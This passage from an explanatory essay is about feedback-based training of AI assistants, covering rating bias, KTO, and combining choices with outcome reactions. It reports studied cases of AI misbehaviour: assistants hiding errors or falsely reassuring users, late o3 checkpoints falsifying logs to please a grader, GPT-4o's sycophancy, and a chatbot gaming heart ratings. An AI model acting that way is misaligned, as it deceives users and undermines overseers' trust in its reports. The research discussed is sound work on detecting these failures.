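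Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Some programs print nothing when they install successfully. A user who takes this silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job will prefer an assistant that prints a long log, even if she would rather not read one. Lang and colleagues call this problem overjustification and the first one deceptive inflation. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that he did last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

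They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever training on the user's impressions leads to worse behaviour than training on the truth would, as long as the same events always leave the same trace. The proof rests on an identity:

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

The behaviour that RLHF selects has a higher apparent value than the best behaviour but a lower true value, so the left-hand side is larger for it. This means that the user either overestimates it more than the best behaviour, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which is overjustification. In the table, hiding errors raises the left-hand side from 0 to 0.9, entirely through overestimation.

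A developer who knew exactly what users believed could correct for some of this. A version of RLHF that took the user's beliefs into account found the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors, so no number of labels can show whether the user minds the arrangement. Lang and colleagues consider one of the three successes lucky, because their theory predicted the same ambiguity there.

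Liang and colleagues consider their problem a different one. They think users mainly struggle to predict consequences, and they point out that full information after the purchase improved little on partial information. The two problems overlap more than this suggests. The television already lacked 8K when the shopper asked about it, and she predicted wrongly because she didn't have the product data that the chatbot had.

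Hindsight helps with hidden facts only if the outcome reveals them. If an office program won't start the next morning, the user will discover that the assistant failed to install it and can lower her rating. But she may never notice a missing security update, so an assistant trained on her later ratings would still have an incentive to hide that error.

People with partial hindsight can also fail to notice a loss. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a shopper that no television in the shop has 8K, and she leaves. Her utility is 0 when it could have been 1, so the regret in the machine-learning sense is 1. But people in the study who bought nothing learned nothing more, so she might thank the chatbot for its apparent honesty. Training on such reactions therefore discourages false promises more than it discourages excessive caution.

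The problem would be even harder if the assistant itself reported the outcome. Lang and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures her that they are growing. Her reaction would come after the outcome, but it would depend on the assistant's words as much as any first impression does.

One response is to have a second model review the whole record. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a monitor to search an assistant's actions for deception. A separate verifier checks what the monitor flags, and the assistant loses reward when the verifier confirms deception. In tests with small models, this reduced deception more than the strongest alternatives did, even when the monitor was weaker than the assistant.

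Such checks may matter more as training goes on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared early and late versions from the training of OpenAI's o3 models. Some copies were led to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership wanted honesty, and others to believe the reverse. The early version behaved much the same under both beliefs. The late version's willingness to break a promise or falsify a log depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Collecting ratings after the outcome would change what a model like this has to do to earn a high rating, but not its tendency to seek one. A developer using hindsight feedback would still need to check what the outcome doesn't show, including whether the shoppers who left empty-handed could have found what they wanted.

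## Collecting reactions from real users and combining them with choices

A chatbot's users experience far more outcomes than a developer could simulate, and some of them come back and say how things went. Developers can collect these reactions through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or from what the user types next. But many reactions come before the outcome, and most users never send one.

### Ratings of conversations that could mislead

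In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models rather than people read the conversations and judged whether each one could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude might distort a user's beliefs by confirming a delusion, her values by calling her partner "toxic" when she asks Claude to judge him, or her actions by writing the messages she sends him.

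Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. These figures are rough. The main classifier came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. Labelling every conversation "mild" would be within one level for all but the severe cases.

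The ratings come from a separate sample of 563,612 conversations between October 2024 and November 2025 in which users had pressed one of the two buttons. About 80% of the ratings were positive. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of positive ratings than average.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or had adopted a moral view from Claude that they later rejected. But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, much as the shopper is satisfied until she finds out that her television lacks 8K.

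However, the low ratings result partly from how the researchers defined the groups. To count as having acted against her values, a user had to say she had done something because of Claude and express regret, resentment or a recognition that it didn't reflect her own judgement. Someone who sent a message Claude had drafted and was pleased with the result was not in the group. Anthropic writes in its summary that users tend to rate these conversations poorly when they appear to have acted on them, but the study shows only that users who regretted acting rated them poorly, which is much less surprising.

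The definition of a false belief has the opposite effect. Its possible signs included both regret and statements such as "thanks for opening my eyes", and people who write that are likely to press thumbs up. A fairer test would compare the ratings of everyone who acted on Claude's advice, whether or not they were glad of it, with those of people who received similar advice and ignored it.

The study also misses people who never returned to the conversation. For example, a man whose girlfriend leaves him after he sends her a message Claude wrote may not come back to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider their counts of actual distortion a probable lower bound. In the main sample, they found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations, signs of false beliefs in 0.048%, and no signs of distorted values.

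The study also does not show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask "am I wrong?" may be more likely to press thumbs up whatever they are told. Training on these high ratings is still risky, because a reward model would learn from the association whatever its cause.

Sharma and colleagues checked whether one of Anthropic's own preference models (another name for reward models) had learned to favour such replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited them, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were distorting about as often as replies picked at random, so the model neither encouraged the behaviour much nor discouraged it. Some of the cases are debatable. In one, an overwhelmed user who hadn't eaten by early afternoon asked the assistant to decide what he should do next. The preference model scored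 a firm instruction to go and eat higher than the same advice followed by a question about what sounded doable. The researchers' classifier counted the firm instruction as distorting, but many hungry people would prefer it.

### Training on thumbs and hearts

OpenAI has described what can happen when such ratings enter training. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

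According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, it is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed to the problem. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

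OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. The trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it had the same weakness as the training data and was unlikely to reveal that weakness. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

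Meta ran a more controlled experiment with its chatbot, which lets users attach a heart to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave predicted hearts alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested each version on at least a million real prompts.

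| Weight on hearts | Hearts received, compared with no weight | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on annotators' pairwise choices. The results in the "bye" column arose because people often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes in the middle of a conversation and several times in a row. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

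Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so the 28% increase means about 28 extra hearts for every 100,000 replies. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who give them tend to keep using the chatbot. When hearts made up a 10-percentage-point larger share of a new user's first-day activity, the user's odds of still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher. This is only a correlation, and people can keep using a service that does them little good. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it probably would not have given the false reply about the televisions a lower score, especially if the chatbot had delivered it warmly.

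### Why silence is not satisfaction

To train their reward model, Han and colleagues labelled a reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't. The zeros include the shopper who got a correct answer and closed the window, the shopper who bought the wrong set and gave up on the chatbot, and everybody who didn't know the heart existed. Grouping these users together does little harm if equally pleased users are equally likely to press the heart, but more if something other than being pleased, such as the end of a conversation, makes them press it.

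When a service counts only the users who press a button, its ratings may not reflect how satisfied its users are overall. About 80% of the rated Claude conversations had a thumbs-up, but the share of satisfied users could be much lower or higher. If 8% of satisfied users and only 2% of dissatisfied users rate a conversation, then 500 satisfied users give 40 thumbs up and 500 dissatisfied users give 10 thumbs down. 80% of the ratings are positive, although only half the users are satisfied. If the two rates were reversed, the same 80% would mean that about 94% of users are satisfied.

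A change over time is equally ambiguous. In the Claude data, the positive share rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Claude may have improved, or the people who pressed the buttons may have changed. Sharma and colleagues point out that as models fail less often at basic tasks, users have fewer such failures to report.

A developer can do better by choosing whom to ask. Suppose she writes to 1,000 random users a month after they received advice, and 300 reply with an average of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. If everyone who didn't reply would have answered 1, the true average is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9. If they all would have answered 5, it is 4.7. The true average is probably far from both limits, but she can't tell from the 300 replies where it is.

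She could narrow the range by offering a randomly chosen half of the users a payment for answering. If more of them reply and their average is lower, the people who usually stay silent are probably less satisfied than those who usually answer. Levitt's coin-toss study used another check, asking a participant's friend. Neither method reaches everybody, but both provide some information about the missing people, which collecting more voluntary ratings would not.

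### Learning from what the user types next

Users who never press a button may still complain in their next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* turns such messages into a training signal without asking anyone to label them. In one example, a user wants a yes or no to the question of whether water is wet. The model answers yes and then adds a full sentence, and the user objects. The method shows the objection to the same model and calculates how likely it would now be to write each word of its original answer. The score for each word is

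log(probability with the user's next message / probability without it)

If a needless word has a probability of 0.5 before the objection and 0.1 after it, its score is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, and training makes the word less likely. When the next message is about something else, the scores stay close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 real conversations that earlier work had filtered for signs of feedback. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. When trained on 14,000 unfiltered conversations, it scored 50.7 and 84.5, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The gains are modest, but they come from messages that developers would otherwise have discarded.

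The filtered collection originally had about 20,000 conversations. About 6,000 of them ended after a single answer, so the method could not use them. Those users may have been satisfied or frustrated.

Follow-up messages are also hard to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback was common, particularly late in a conversation, but almost all of it was negative. Some of the praise was harmful to train on, because users were praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. GPT-4o-mini was right only about 55% of the time when it sorted the messages in whole conversations into praise, complaint or neither.

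Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to questions that had drawn complaints, either with or without the complaint, and trained small models on the results. Vicuna-7B scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short, hand-written questions, when trained on the answers written with the complaint (6.86 against 6.38 with one source of conversations). But the same training gave it a lower score on WildBench, which has longer and more demanding questions from real users (23.4 against 28.0). They suggest that users already state what they want in WildBench requests, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes strays from the instructions.

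Meta's *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) turns users' follow-up messages into pairwise choices. When a user complains about an answer, a model rewrites it to address the complaint, and the rewrite becomes the preferred answer in a pair with the original. A second method ranks possible answers with a reward model that is given a description of the user based on their long-term history.

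All these methods replace the annotator's reaction with the user's, which is an improvement when the annotator doesn't know what the user wanted. But the user may still react before she knows the outcome. Someone who runs a program may report the outcome within a minute by pasting in the error message, but someone who asks whether to leave her job will usually send her next message before she has done anything. Whether a new user is still using the chatbot in her second week is a later signal, but Han and colleagues warn that this kind of signal can be much harder to model. She may have read forty replies by then, and nothing shows which of them brought her back.

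### Training on one rating at a time

A buyer who rates her television a month after buying it gives one rating, but the Bradley-Terry formula needs a winner and a loser.

One solution is to train a reward model to predict the rating itself, as Han and colleagues did with hearts. To measure how much accuracy a model loses without comparisons, they took a public dataset of answer pairs that annotators had compared, randomly removed one answer from each pair, and marked the remaining answers good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better answer of a pair than one trained on the complete pairs. The gap shrank as the number of examples grew.

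Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), an early method of this kind, skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point and become less sensitive the further they are from it. Let r be the logarithm of how much likelier the assistant is than the starting model to write an answer, and let z₀ be the reference point, roughly the average of r over the assistant's answers. As *SLIME* (2026) sets out, each rated answer then adds one of two penalties:

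penalty for an approved answer = λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

penalty for a rejected answer = λ_U × σ(β(r − z₀))

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and β sets how steep it is. If β and both weights are 1 and z₀ is 0, every answer has a penalty of 0.5 at the start of training, when r is 0. Raising r to 1 then cuts the penalty for an approved answer to 0.27 and increases the penalty for a rejected one to 0.73, so training makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

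Because the curve flattens at both ends, a rating of an answer far from the reference point has little effect. The slope is 0.25 at the reference point and only 0.018 at a distance of 4. A mistaken thumbs-down on an answer that the assistant already strongly favours therefore does less damage, but the assistant may also never learn from a correct thumbs-down on such an answer.

The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for unequal numbers of approved and rejected answers. If a dataset has one approved answer for every ten rejected ones, a developer can count each approval about ten times as heavily. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this by discarding 90% of the approved answers in a dataset. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the remainder did at least as well as one trained with DPO on the full set of pairs.

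That result is encouraging for anyone with few ratings, but the researchers discarded answers at random, as Han and colleagues did when they broke up their pairs, whereas real users don't drop out at random. If people who regret a purchase are the least likely to return, no choice of weights will recover their missing ratings, because the weights only balance the approvals and rejections that the developer has.

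Single ratings also depend on the question. Someone who asks how to recover a deleted file may give a thumbs-down to the best possible answer, because the file is gone. When a user compares two answers to the same question, the question's effect cancels. With single ratings, the developer has to assume that good and bad answers are given to unsolvable problems equally often.

When Liu and colleagues trained two small models with KTO on the praise and complaints of real users, the results were mixed:

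| Model | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after | WildBench before | WildBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 6.09 | 6.09 and 6.15 | 26.0 | 21.3 and 24.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.09 | 3.88 and 5.08 | −19.0 | −18.8 and 11.7 |

The two figures after training come from two sources of conversations, a site where people test chatbots and a free service where people mostly used a chatbot for everyday tasks. The free service's conversations gave the better result in all four comparisons. Mistral, which started out weak, improved a lot with them, while Vicuna barely improved on the easier test and did worse than before on the harder one.

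### A model of choices and reactions together

Pairwise choices are plentiful and arrive too early. Reactions to outcomes are scarce and depend on luck. A developer who has both can write down what each one measures. Let v be an answer's value to the user once she has acted on it, and a its initial appeal, which is whatever makes it attractive beforehand without doing her any good. Choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but with the sum of the two as the score:

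P(A preferred to B) = σ((v_A + a_A) − (v_B + a_B))

A later reaction leaves out the initial appeal but has problems of its own:

reaction = v + b + luck

Luck averages out to zero over many users. The term b stands for adaptation and every other influence that doesn't average out, such as a false belief the user still holds.

In a hypothetical case, a user asks whether her business plan will work. An honest answer would point out its flaw, while a flattering one would praise the plan.

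| | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Honest minus flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Initial appeal | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Score learned from choices | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Average reaction if b is 0 for both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average reaction if b is 1.5 after flattery | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The gap in the choice scores is −1, so people choose the honest answer only 27% of the time. Collecting a million choices would make that estimate more precise, but the reward model would still favour flattery.

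Suppose that b is 0 and that luck gives reactions a standard deviation of 3, three times the difference in value. If the developer assigns the answers at random, the sample-size rule for trials says she needs 16 × 3² = 144 people per answer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If luck follows a bell curve, even one reaction to each answer correctly favours honesty 59% of the time, and the averages of 16 reactions to each do so 83% of the time.

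This gain disappears in the last row of the table. Perhaps the flattered users have put their savings into the plan and persuaded themselves that it is going well, which adds 1.5 to their reactions. Flattery now leads by 0.5. With 144 people per answer, the averages favour honesty only about 8% of the time, and with 1,000 they almost never do. In general, choices mislead her when the difference in appeal outweighs the difference in value, and reactions mislead her when the difference in b does. Switching from choices to reactions therefore helps only if b distorts the comparison less than appeal does.

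Missing reactions can have the same effect. In the case where b is 0, if every user whose reaction would be negative leaves without giving it, the remaining reactions average about 2.8 for the honest answer and 2.4 for the flattering one. The honest answer still ranks higher, but the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.4, and the developer now needs about 360 responses per answer to detect it. If only users who got the flattering answer leave when they are unhappy, the averages are 1 for the honest answer and 2.4 for the flattering one, so the flattering answer ranks higher.

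### Putting the two together

It would be a mistake here to average the two measurements and give more weight to the more precise one. That works only when both measure the same quantity, and the choices include an appeal that the reactions don't. With 10,000 choices and 144 reactions per answer, the choices are so much more precise that they would get 99.6% of the weight, and the combined gap would be −0.99. The developer would have paid for 288 follow-up surveys and ended up with almost exactly the reward model she had before.

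She can instead use the reactions to measure the appeal. Choices give a gap of −1 and unbiased reactions give 1, so the difference, −2, must be the gap in appeal. If flattery adds about the same appeal to other answers, she can correct choices for which she has no reactions. Suppose that in a new pair, people pick the honest answer over the flattering one 40% of the time. The gap in choice scores is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. Adding back the 2 points of appeal gives 1.59, so the honest answer is better. The precision of the correction is limited by the 288 reactions used to estimate it. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 2.7, and the honest answer would still be better in this pair if the correction were at the lower end.

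One weakness of this method is that flattery may add more appeal to advice about a novel than to advice about a tax return, so the developer should measure its effect on several kinds of question. Another is that one star in a survey may not equal one unit in the Bradley-Terry formula. To convert between them, she would have to use pairs of answers that are equally appealing but differ in some fact that matters to the user.

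The third weak point is that each pair of answers gives two measured gaps, one from choices and one from reactions, but the model has three unknown gaps, in value, appeal and b. The developer can find the first two only by assuming something about the third, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

An experiment can solve part of it. The developer could show a random half of the flattered users the facts, such as an accountant's view of how the business is doing, before they rate the advice, and show the other half the same facts right after they rate it. If false belief explains the whole 1.5, the informed half will average 0 and the uninformed half 1.5, and she can subtract the difference. If the users have instead come to care less about profit and more about being their own boss, both halves will average 1.5. She would then know that the ratings don't rest on a mistake about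 the accounts, but not whether to count the change as a bias or as part of what the users now value.
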